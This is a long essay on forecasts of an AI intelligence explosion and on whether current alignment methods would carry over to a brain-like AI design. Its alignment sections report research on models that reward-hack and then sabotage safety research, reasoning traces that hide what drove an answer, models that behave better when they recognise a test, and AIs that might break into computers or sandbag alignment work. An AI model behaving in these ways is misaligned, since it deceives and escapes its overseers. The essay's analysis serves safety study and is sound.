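$$r = \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 2.4} \approx \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the chosen ranges. The more useful finding is that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. When the simulations are ranked by efficiency growth, explosions occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

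Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely, so the same division gives very different values of $r$. Patel and Han's gain of 1.57-fold a year, for a fixed training budget, would make $r$ about 0.5. A threefold gain would make it 1.3, and the tenfold gain that Ho guessed for Epoch AI would make it 2.7. These values imply outcomes ranging from a quick fizzle to a strong explosion, though they are based on the efficiency of training AI, and Tadepalli is mainly interested in the efficiency of running it.

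Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already sustaining itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training efficiency improves 2.7-fold. In their model, the loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points also make research at least 2.7 times as productive, which works out to about 15 percent per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. Its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive by the end of roughly that period. Even if all of that was new,

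$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high, so the true value may be lower still. They also think the effect of each point is growing, and an average over more than a year would hide a recent rise.

A loop that passes the threshold can also stall if AI can improve only part of the training process. For example, if training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

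### Running out of experiments

Even brilliant researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a learning algorithm usually means training something with it. If they need more experiments as ideas get harder to find, a fixed stock of chips could stop an explosion. Davidson puts this objection in economic terms in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

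$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is the compute for experiments and $L$ is the amount of research labor. All three equal 1 today. The number $\rho$ describes how easily labor can replace compute. When $\rho$ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with $K$ fixed at 1 the speed can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$:

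| $\rho$ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. At −0.4, a value Epoch AI took from American manufacturing, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software improve only about six times as fast as it does now. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

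Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide. They typically covered changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, while an explosion would increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Factories need years to reorganize around a new mix of workers and machines, but fast-thinking AI might reorganize in days. Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible, because enough good researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the hopeless ones early.

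More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson reports that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that the world's chips can run fell, because training runs grew faster than the chip supply. This weighs against the objection that only such experiments really count and that each still takes as large a share of the computing budget when algorithms improve. Davidson concludes that $\rho$ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so the ceiling would have little effect early in an explosion but could have a large effect later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone delivers a gain of five orders of magnitude within a year despite the bottleneck.

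Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off between compute and labor at AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If it can easily replace labor, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated the size of this response at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, expressing it as the elasticity of substitution, which equals $1/(1-\rho)$. A value above 1 means there is no ceiling.

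Counting raw compute gave an estimate of 2.58. Counting how many experiments of the largest size the compute could support gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

The data can't settle that. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research and development compute that year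 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs, a ratio of about nine to one rather than one to three.

The objection applies mainly to developing a compact design in the first place. If Byrnes's guess about training compute is right, a company that already had such a design could do about 20,000 full-size training runs a day in the largest known data center.

### What fixed chips do to past trends

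Past algorithmic gains were often larger for larger training runs, which makes progress on a fixed set of chips harder to forecast. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms put the gain at 21,400-fold with compute budgets growing as they did, but at only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute fixed, the compute requirement halves about every 13 months instead of every 7.

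That would cut $r$ nearly in half, enough to take it from 1.2 to about 0.65. But Davidson and Houlden's final number already includes a similar reduction, so applying this one as well would count the same effect twice. Their adjustment for fixed hardware, based on image recognition, multiplied $r$ by 9/16, or 0.56, and the new comparison gives 7/13, or 0.54. This agreement gives their method some support. A more serious worry is that nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. Without another discovery of that size, progress on fixed chips could be much slower.

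Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ to a million changes nothing, because the company doesn't have the compute to take advantage of it. An explosion in algorithms would then produce no explosion in capability.

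But the same dependence on scale can make an explosion more likely. If larger computers make new improvements possible, a company that has just built much larger ones may have many improvements left to find. Forethought imagines training runs growing from about 10²⁷ FLOP to 10³² before AI takes over the research. The AI would then search among algorithms that nobody could have tested before, and the rate at which people found improvements on smaller machines would be a poor guide to how many remained. Scale dependence therefore weakens the evidence from past trends, both for and against an explosion.

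### A jump without a loop

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff for a different reason. Once a new kind of AI does anything that seems impressive and close to general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to take only about 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He expects at most about two years to pass from when the method seems irrelevant to when it produces superintelligence. The gap could be zero, because a single training run might pass through every stage in between.

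Byrnes thinks the hard part of building a brain-like AI comes before it does anything impressive. LLMs acquired many human abilities early by imitating human text, but a brain-like AI would have to learn them from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Any flaw that could keep it from surpassing people would probably also have kept it from catching up with them. Once it caught up, engineers could give it more "neurons", run it faster, and make copies that pool what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult the papers on the details of the brain, which he estimates number 100,000. Those papers would be much more useful once somebody understood the general principle.

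Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a simple way to compare this with the feedback loop:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, people would need millions of person-years to get from an early general AI to superintelligence. If it took 3 million person-years, 3,000 researchers would need a thousand years. For them to finish in one year, AI would have to multiply their efforts a thousandfold, so this route depends on a huge increase in optimization power. Byrnes instead expects recalcitrance to be very low. If the work took 30 person-years, fifteen people could finish it in two years without help from AI.

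Byrnes considers recursive self-improvement possible but not very important. He expects that by the time the AI could redesign itself, the same general ability would already have made it good at almost everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already short transition.

### Chips that are already installed

Existing data centers would make a jump much more consequential. The largest known one has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, so it could run 1.5 million copies of a human-level AI that needed one such chip to run at human speed. If the AI needed a thousand chips because of memory, as in Cannell's example, those chips could run a thousand copies at once, and the total would still be 1.5 million. If each copy needed a thousand chips to itself, the data center could run only 1,500.

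A copy that worked around the clock would put in about 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee:

| What one copy needs | Copies in one data center | Person-years of work per year |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1.5 million | 6.6 million |
| 1,000 GPUs, shared among 1,000 copies | 1.5 million | 6.6 million |
| 1,000 GPUs to itself | 1,500 | 6,600 |

In the first two cases, one data center could do the millions of person-years of work described in *AI 2027* within about a year, so a jump to human level could start a powerful feedback loop, combining the two kinds of takeoff. Even 1,500 copies could do 30 person-years of work in 40 hours if the work divided perfectly, though it wouldn't. Byrnes expects the world's chips to be able to run hundreds of millions of copies.

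A small team that discovered a compact design would still need access to chips it doesn't own. The design would spread only as fast as the team could rent chips, find a partner or, in Byrnes's worst case, have the AI break into other people's computers. If a company with its own data centers made the discovery, there would be almost no delay.

### Greenblatt's case for a slower jump

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that AI could far exceed human ability, but thinks Byrnes leaves out most of the steps along the way. Like Christiano, he expects weaker versions of the new design to come first, which would make the transition longer and easier to notice.

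Byrnes doesn't deny that weak versions would exist, but he thinks few people would pay attention to them because they wouldn't do anything LLMs can't already do. His forecast covers only the time after the new AI does something LLMs can't. This defense is consistent, but it makes the forecast easier to satisfy as LLMs improve. In late 2026, an AI that outdid LLMs in mathematics would already be superhuman at it. The gap between "better than LLMs" and superintelligence is therefore smaller than when Byrnes wrote in 2025.

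Another participant in the discussion supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution works through small changes and generally keeps those that help the animal right away, so the brain's design should consist of many parts that were each useful when they evolved. If there are 20 such parts, engineers might build a fairly capable AI after finding a few of them and spend years looking for the rest.

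The evolutionary argument makes an all-or-nothing design unlikely, but it doesn't show that the intermediate stages would look impressive next to LLMs. One of the 20 parts might provide most of the benefit, and engineers might find the parts in a different order from evolution. People developed steam engines through a series of cruder ones that worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Byrnes adds that a part can help an animal without letting an AI do anything LLMs can't.

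Greenblatt also expects companies to combine the new method with existing ones. They could train a brain-like learner on the best human examples, using 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make it useful earlier, at a lower level of underlying ability. Byrnes thinks this would do more harm than good. A person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it in similar situations would only interfere with her learning. Greenblatt replies that LLMs learn more than reflexes from imitation, since training on assorted computer code makes them better at many other things. His position looks stronger now than it did in 2025, because LLMs that began by imitating people have since made original discoveries in mathematics. It is still unknown whether a brain-like algorithm could use the same training.

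Greenblatt's most important objection concerns computing power. If someone will eventually train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, he expects somebody to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year earlier, using a less efficient version of the same algorithm on a much bigger cluster. This is plausible, because with the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra, a laboratory could train a version nearly 400,000 times less efficient than the one Byrnes imagines. If researchers made the new method ten times more efficient each year, that version would arrive more than five years before the compact one. Even if they made it a thousand times more efficient each year, there would be almost two years of warning.

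The warning would come only if two conditions held. A laboratory would have to spend a large part of its budget on a method that had not yet produced anything impressive, instead of on training a better LLM. Extra compute would also have to make up for the missing insight, which isn't always possible. More uranium, for example, doesn't help a reactor whose builders don't know they need to slow the neutrons down. But if a rough version of the algorithm works at all, Greenblatt is probably right that somebody with a large cluster will get there first.

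Finally, Greenblatt disputes the lesson that Byrnes draws from Go. He measures ability in standard deviations, a unit for how far a player stands above the typical one. A skilled player is at about 2, the best human at 4.5 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. For AlphaZero, ten times more compute seems to have bought 2 to 4 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase buys $s$, the climb from skilled to strongly superhuman takes

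$$10^{5.5/s}$$

times more compute, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30 to 300 times. For the work of top human experts, he expects $s$ to be only about 1.2, which would make the factor around 38,000.

Byrnes replies that LLMs correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison doesn't favor a brain in a basement, because it suggests that LLMs will automate a large share of human work first, and that the new method will then need a year or two and vast compute to overtake the best people.

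How much these factors would slow things down depends on how much compute the first human-level version of the new AI needs. If Byrnes is right about that amount, 300 times as much is about a thousandth of what went into Astra, and 38,000 times as much is about a tenth. Existing data centers could supply either immediately. But if the first human-level version needs as much compute as Astra did, a further factor of 300 would take about three and a half years of fivefold annual growth in training budgets, unless the algorithms improved in the meantime. People who disagree about speed therefore largely disagree about how efficient the first good version will be.

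### Forecasts from late 2026

Recent forecasts mostly concern the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

Erdil attributes the difference to how strongly each of them believes in a software-only explosion, in which AI makes something like ten years of progress in six months with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in one, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will completely automate AI research in 2027. He expects some of current AI's weaknesses, including its need for so much data, to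 disappear fairly quickly after that.

If Kokotajlo is right, automated research will give LLMs one of the main advantages of a compact design as a by-product. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI he expects would probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive, though he said nobody really knew. Both expect a takeoff lasting months or a few years, but Kokotajlo expects it much sooner and from technology that companies already have.

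Erdil also predicted that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. How many hours of practice the AI needs for each new game will matter for the prospects of a compact design.

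## What would happen to present alignment methods

If a compact design became superhuman within two years of first looking useful, its developers would have little time to invent new ways of making it safe. They would have to start with existing alignment methods, meaning methods of getting an AI to do what its developers intend. Researchers have developed most of these on LLMs, and some of the field's optimism depends on LLMs too. *How hard a problem is alignment* says that its author has become less worried over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them, but still guesses that the field has done only 10 to 20 percent of the work.

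### Learning to behave from human text

An LLM gets much of its conduct from the text it learns to predict. After pretraining it can already produce polite, honest and helpful answers, along with rude and incoherent ones, and developers use feedback to make the good ones more common. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ that matches their choices. Further training then favors high-scoring answers but keeps the model close to its pretrained version. If the pretrained model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the ideal result is

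$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how close the model stays. Suppose it answers helpfully 10 percent of the time, and the helpful answer scores higher by $5\beta$. Training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^5$, or about 148, so the model now gives it 94 percent of the time. But if an answer starts with a probability of practically zero, it stays there. The feedback selects from what pretraining supplied.

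*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) uses partly made-up figures to illustrate how much pretraining contributes to a model's chance of producing a particular difficult proof. That chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ for a network with random weights, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after human feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement. A small language model trained on human text would keep this advantage, but a brain-like AI that began with random weights and learned only from reward would have no learned human behavior to select from.

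Companies now do much more reinforcement learning than when they introduced this method, and such training can have side effects. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage a piece of safety research in 12 percent of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. This probably worked because the model had learned from human text that cheating with permission isn't a betrayal. An AI that hadn't learned from human text might not distinguish between cheating with permission and cheating without it.

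### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. The text is informative partly because a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a model that needs a long chain of steps has to write down intermediate results and read them back. It writes them in a human language because it learned from human writing.

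In a 2025 paper, Tomek Korbak and dozens of colleagues from AI companies and research institutes called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. That reasoning already omits some of what influences a model's answers. In another 2025 study, Anthropic put hints in questions and examined the cases where a model had used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

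Compact designs could easily lack a readable record of their reasoning. The Tiny Recursive Model applies its network 336 times to a Sudoku and passes only blocks of numbers from one step to the next. LLMs could also stop reasoning in words, since researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a language model can reason by feeding lists of numbers back into itself instead. A brain-like AI might talk to itself, as people do, but people also do a lot of thinking that they can't put into words.

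### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. One common tool describes the activity $x$ of a layer as a sum of patterns:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Fitting this equation produces a large collection of patterns $d_i$. Each $f_i$ measures how strongly pattern $d_i$ is present, and nearly all the $f_i$ are zero at any moment. Researchers then name a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most. In 2025 Anthropic used a related tool to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it. The company's researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

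In a reply under *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt says he expects interpretability and human feedback to transfer to brain-like AI. Research on game-playing systems supports him on interpretability. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published a way to extract ideas from it that were new to people. They taught these ideas to four grandmasters, who then did better on related puzzles. Also in 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues located the plan inside a small network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, and changed the network's behavior by altering that plan.

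Interpretability tools benefit from two features of LLMs that a compact design might not have. The patterns in an LLM come with examples in words, so they are fairly easy to name, whereas a system that learned from video or its own actions would have many patterns with no text attached. An LLM's weights also normally stay fixed after training. If an AI kept learning as it worked, a map of its patterns would slowly go out of date, so researchers would have to keep checking that each pattern still meant the same thing.

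Byrnes expects a brain-like design to have a separate part, the critic, that estimates how good each possible plan is. This separation might make the estimates easier to find. Researchers could then watch them rise and fall, but would still have to work out which features of a plan raised its estimate.

### Testing one model before the next

Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do and how it behaves, and earlier models give them some idea of what to expect. Testing works best if each model is only a little stronger than the last and doesn't change afterward. Frontier LLMs take so long to train that developers have time to study one before the next is ready.

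Alignment tests are already difficult to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained the reasoning model o3 not to break rules covertly. In their tests, its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also became more likely to recognize that it was being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the fall.

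If an AI keeps learning, a good test result can become outdated. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI might not understand something when testers ask about it, but could figure it out later. A model that knew no virology would pass a test for dangerous virology knowledge, but might then learn the subject from the literature within days. Testers would have to measure how quickly it learns as well as what it knows. Human reviewers would have a similar problem with its work. If an AI had spent six months building up a company, someone reviewing one of its decisions wouldn't know what it had learned along the way.

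Continual learning has an advantage too. When an LLM's good behavior breaks down in an unfamiliar situation, nothing corrects it until someone retrains the model. In the design Byrnes expects, the reward function keeps responding to whatever the AI does, so it would correct many such mistakes. The exceptions he sees are actions that can't be undone and experiences the AI might avoid because they would change what it wants, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug.

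Low training costs would also help. If Byrnes's guess about compute is right, researchers could train thousands of copies on different reward functions and compare the results, which nobody can do with a frontier LLM. But the copies would have to be weak enough to study safely, and with such an efficient algorithm they might not stay weak for long.

### Where a brain-like AI's goals would come from

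Byrnes thinks the loss of imitation matters far more than the loss of any particular tool. When an LLM learns that a word comes next in a text, it also becomes more likely to produce that word. Hearing a sentence changes a person's predictions about sounds, but the brain can't turn those predictions directly into speech, which requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat. People copy one another because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, or avoid it because a despised classmate does.

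An AI that learned as the brain does but had no social feelings would treat human behavior as information. If it watched Ahmed stand in line for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but it wouldn't pick up any desire to wait its turn. Its desires would come from its reward function, the code that scores what happens to it.

Programmers often reward the wrong thing by accident. One program that learned to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever. A more capable learner could exploit such loopholes in the real world. If it got a reward whenever people were happy, for example, the surest way to get the reward might be to drug them. Penalizing lies has a similar problem, because the penalty comes only when somebody notices the lie, and an AI could learn just to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects the usual result to be an AI that is nice only as long as it benefits from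 being nice.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument to LLMs. Byrnes reasons that the only practical ways for an AI to find impressive actions are to copy people who already know what to do or to search for whatever achieves its goal, and that only copying brings some human decency with it. He imagines millions of LLMs in a sealed box for thousands of years, trying to develop new sciences as humanity did. They would need some method for deciding which new ideas to keep, and in time that method would influence them more than anything they had learned from human text. LLMs have already gone beyond human knowledge in mathematics, so by this reasoning they are a greater concern now than they were in 2025.

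Greenblatt doubts that the two kinds of AI are so separate. He thinks that if AI does shift toward systems like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to plan in games without being told the rules, developers will probably get there gradually and use LLMs as parts of the new systems. An AI that started from human text would at least have human concepts, and perhaps some human habits. Byrnes would expect the habits to fade as the AI kept learning, but nobody has let such a system learn for long enough to find out. Byrnes's argument is strongest for a design with no imitation of humans, but if imitation made the AI more useful, companies would have a commercial reason to include it.

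The other common reply is that brains can produce kindness. In a comment quoted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, one participant points out that evolution didn't deliberately make humans kind, so AI could still have some kindness even if deliberate alignment fails. Byrnes spends much of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* on what keeps people from being ruthless. He answers that evolution gave them social instincts, which an AI wouldn't have unless somebody wrote them into its code.

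This fits a picture of the brain that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also presents, in which one part learns almost anything and another, mostly hardwired, part determines what the first tries to learn. The hardwired part may be fairly simple. Byrnes guesses that the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code produces human compassion and respect for norms. If so, kindness, like intelligence, could have a compact design, though nobody has found one for either.

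In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes tries to work out what such code should contain. One ingredient is a reward when somebody the AI cares about feels good. Alone, this could lead an AI to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. A second ingredient is a reward when others approve of the AI, which in people develops into pride in being honest and helpful. He worries that this pride may depend on some chance of getting caught and would weaken in an AI far more powerful than anyone around it. The AI might also care about the wrong things, just as some people care a good deal about teddy bears while most feel nothing for bacteria.

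The human example therefore shows that a learning system can care about others, but humans grow up together and have roughly equal power. When people have had too much power, they have often abused it. Still, programmers would have some advantages over evolution. They could leave out spite and the desire for status, and they would write the reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape it only through selection over generations. This is one reason Byrnes considers himself more hopeful than Yudkowsky about solving the technical problem.

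### Having AI do the alignment research

AI could also help invent the missing methods. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next AI safe, measure its risks, and hold back development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

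Carlsmith's plan depends on a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI can greatly improve safety research but can't yet overpower humanity. He isn't sure it exists, or that it would last long enough to be useful. He also lists three deeper problems. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, an AI with its own aims may do the work badly on purpose, and any AI good enough to help may already be dangerous.

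Byrnes thinks the third problem is close to fatal for brain-like AI. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that by the time such an AI could contribute anything meaningful to alignment, it could very easily invent superintelligence. Its developers would already be close to it and would need only a bit more trial and error, while alignment would require difficult conceptual work on problems nobody had yet seen. The range of capability in which the AI could help with alignment but not yet invent superintelligence would therefore be very narrow or nonexistent.

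Carlsmith agrees that a new kind of AI could upset his assumptions. But he thinks that if nobody knows which method will succeed, and the AI isn't scheming, the natural starting assumption is that alignment research is about as hard to automate as other research. He cares most about how people can check the results. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about alignment work that people can check in such ways, and less hopeful about work that resembles philosophy or futurism, where people have a worse record of telling good ideas from bad.

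Results since then support both Byrnes and Carlsmith. LLMs have found the central ideas of major proofs without being anything like the AI that Byrnes fears, so it now looks more likely that AI can do original work before it becomes uncontrollable. But a computer could check those proofs. The best public test on alignment itself is Anthropic's experiment on learning from a weaker model. Claude got a near-perfect score, but this didn't lead to a clear improvement in production, which is the kind of evaluation failure that worries Carlsmith.

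If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, today's LLMs may be in the "sweet spot", capable enough to help with alignment research but not yet too dangerous to use. People could use them to study reward functions for a design that doesn't exist yet. This would avoid asking the new AI to help align itself, but somebody would still have to recognize a correct answer, and every developer who might build the design would need access to that answer. A critic commenting on Carlsmith's essay notes that each company has its own limit on what it can safely handle, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

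### Designs that people can check

Some researchers would rather build AI that people can understand from the start. MIRI spent years on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and choose. One of its best results, a 2016 algorithm, assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, but it is far too slow to run on interesting problems. MIRI has since moved most of its effort to campaigning, and the research hasn't produced a design for a capable AI.

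In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed training an ordinary neural network to do a task, then having an AI extract what the network learned as a readable program and write a proof that the program is safe. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short program that people trust can check it, even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote the proof.

Tegmark's group tried the extraction step on small networks in 2024. Its system turned each network's internal states into whole numbers or bits, looked for simple formulas that connected them, and wrote the result as Python code. It solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding two binary numbers, and GPT-4 couldn't program 13 of those 32. These networks had learned algorithms that can be described simply. Nobody has done the same for a network that holds as much knowledge as an LLM, and there may be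 no short program to extract from one.

Also in 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into a program led by Dalrymple to develop these ideas.

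AI has since made the proofs much easier to obtain. In 2025 Tegmark and others gave LLMs more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for a program to meet each one, with a proof that it did. The success rate was 82 percent in one programming language, 44 percent in a second and 27 percent in a third. A year later, AI was writing computer-checked proofs of results that experts had been unable to prove for decades. The other two parts of the framework, the specification and the model of the world, haven't improved nearly as much.

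Dalrymple's approach could work with a compact design, but a compact design isn't necessarily readable. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AI would hold about 10 gigabytes of learned knowledge. Reading that much ordinary text at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 13 years, and the AI's knowledge wouldn't be stored as text. Making a network readable can also make it less compact. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The parts that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models and much easier to understand, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute for the same ability.

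Self-modification causes a further problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed in 2013. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove, using a set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. To approve the replacement in general, it has to show that whatever $T$ proves to be safe really is safe. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that

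$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$". The program can therefore trust a future proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so it would have to check all the replacement's actions in advance. It could approve a replacement with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Logicians have found partial ways around this, and people trust one another without any such proof. The theorem does show that a safety proof for one version of a program doesn't automatically extend to the versions it builds.

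### A readable planner for a reservoir

A made-up example shows how much a readable program can guarantee. A planning program controls the gates of a dam, and the town beside the reservoir floods if the water rises above 100 million cubic meters. Each day the program lists many possible schedules for releasing water, predicts their results, rejects any that would cause a flood, and picks the one that generates the most electricity. This takes perhaps 20 lines of code, which any programmer can check.

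In the first version, the predictions come from simple arithmetic:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + I_t - R_t$$

$V_t$ is the water in the reservoir on day $t$, $I_t$ is the inflow and $R_t$ is the release, all in millions of cubic meters. The gates can release at most 3 a day. The engineers assume that the worst storm brings 5 a day for five days. With the gates fully open, the water rises by at most $5 \times (5-3) = 10$, so the town can't flood if the planner never lets the reservoir go above 90 before a storm. This is a proof that a computer can check.

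But if a storm brings 6 a day, the water rises by 15 and reaches 105. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions was false. The specification also leaves out everyone who lives below the dam, and opening the gates fully might flood them instead.

The second version uses a learned network to predict rainfall, electricity demand and what people downstream will do. It wastes less water because it doesn't have to prepare for the worst storm every day. The planner's 20 lines haven't changed, and the engineers can still prove that it never picks a schedule it predicts will cause a flood, but they can no longer prove that there will be no flood, because that depends on the network's predictions.

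Searching makes the network's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose that one schedule in 1,000 is dangerous but looks safe to the network, and that the mistakes are independent. Then the chance that at least one of $N$ schedules is of this kind is $1 - 0.999^N$:

| Schedules the planner considers | Chance that at least one is dangerous but looks safe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
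| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

A schedule that ignores flood risk can keep more water for electricity, so it will often look better than the safe schedules, and the planner will choose it. A more thorough search can therefore make the system less safe, even though the network is right 99.9 percent of the time.

Adding a rule such as "never endanger a person" would be harder still. The rule would have to refer to the numbers inside the network that represent danger to a person, and those numbers aren't labeled. Even if the engineers found the right ones, further learning could change what they represent. If the planner could choose to install new software, it might also replace the 20 lines that everyone had checked.

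The readable part is still useful. After a near miss, the engineers could see which prediction led to the decision and lower the limit from 90 to 85 without retraining anything. They could also accept the lost electricity and keep the simple arithmetic as a backup that overrides the network, which would restore the guarantee for storms within the assumed limit. This backup works because the physics of a reservoir is simple, but nobody has an equally simple equation for what is good for people.

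Byrnes likewise wants the reward function of a brain-like AI to be readable code, but he expects everything the AI learns to be hard to read. The reward code would have to detect something like a friend's distress in those learned patterns, so he studies how the brain does it.

### Work that would help either way

Some of the most useful preparation for brain-like AI would still help if large trained networks remain dominant. Better reward functions, for example, would also help with LLMs, because reinforcement learning now shapes more of what they do. Byrnes doesn't think that sticking with LLMs would avoid the problem, since LLMs good enough to count as AGI would probably invent the more dangerous brain-like design themselves.

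Interpretability researchers could spend more time on systems that never learned from human text, and on systems whose weights keep changing. The work on chess and Sokoban is a good start, and small networks are cheap enough for a university to study. If interpretability tools fail on these systems, it would be better to find out before anyone depends on the tools.

The measures Carlsmith lists for making the world harder to attack are useful whatever the AI's design. They include securing software, some of it with formal proofs, and improving disease surveillance and vaccine production. They would also help against human criminals and natural epidemics. Formal proofs are most practical for tasks like securing software, because it is much easier to specify what encryption software should do than what a good future looks like.

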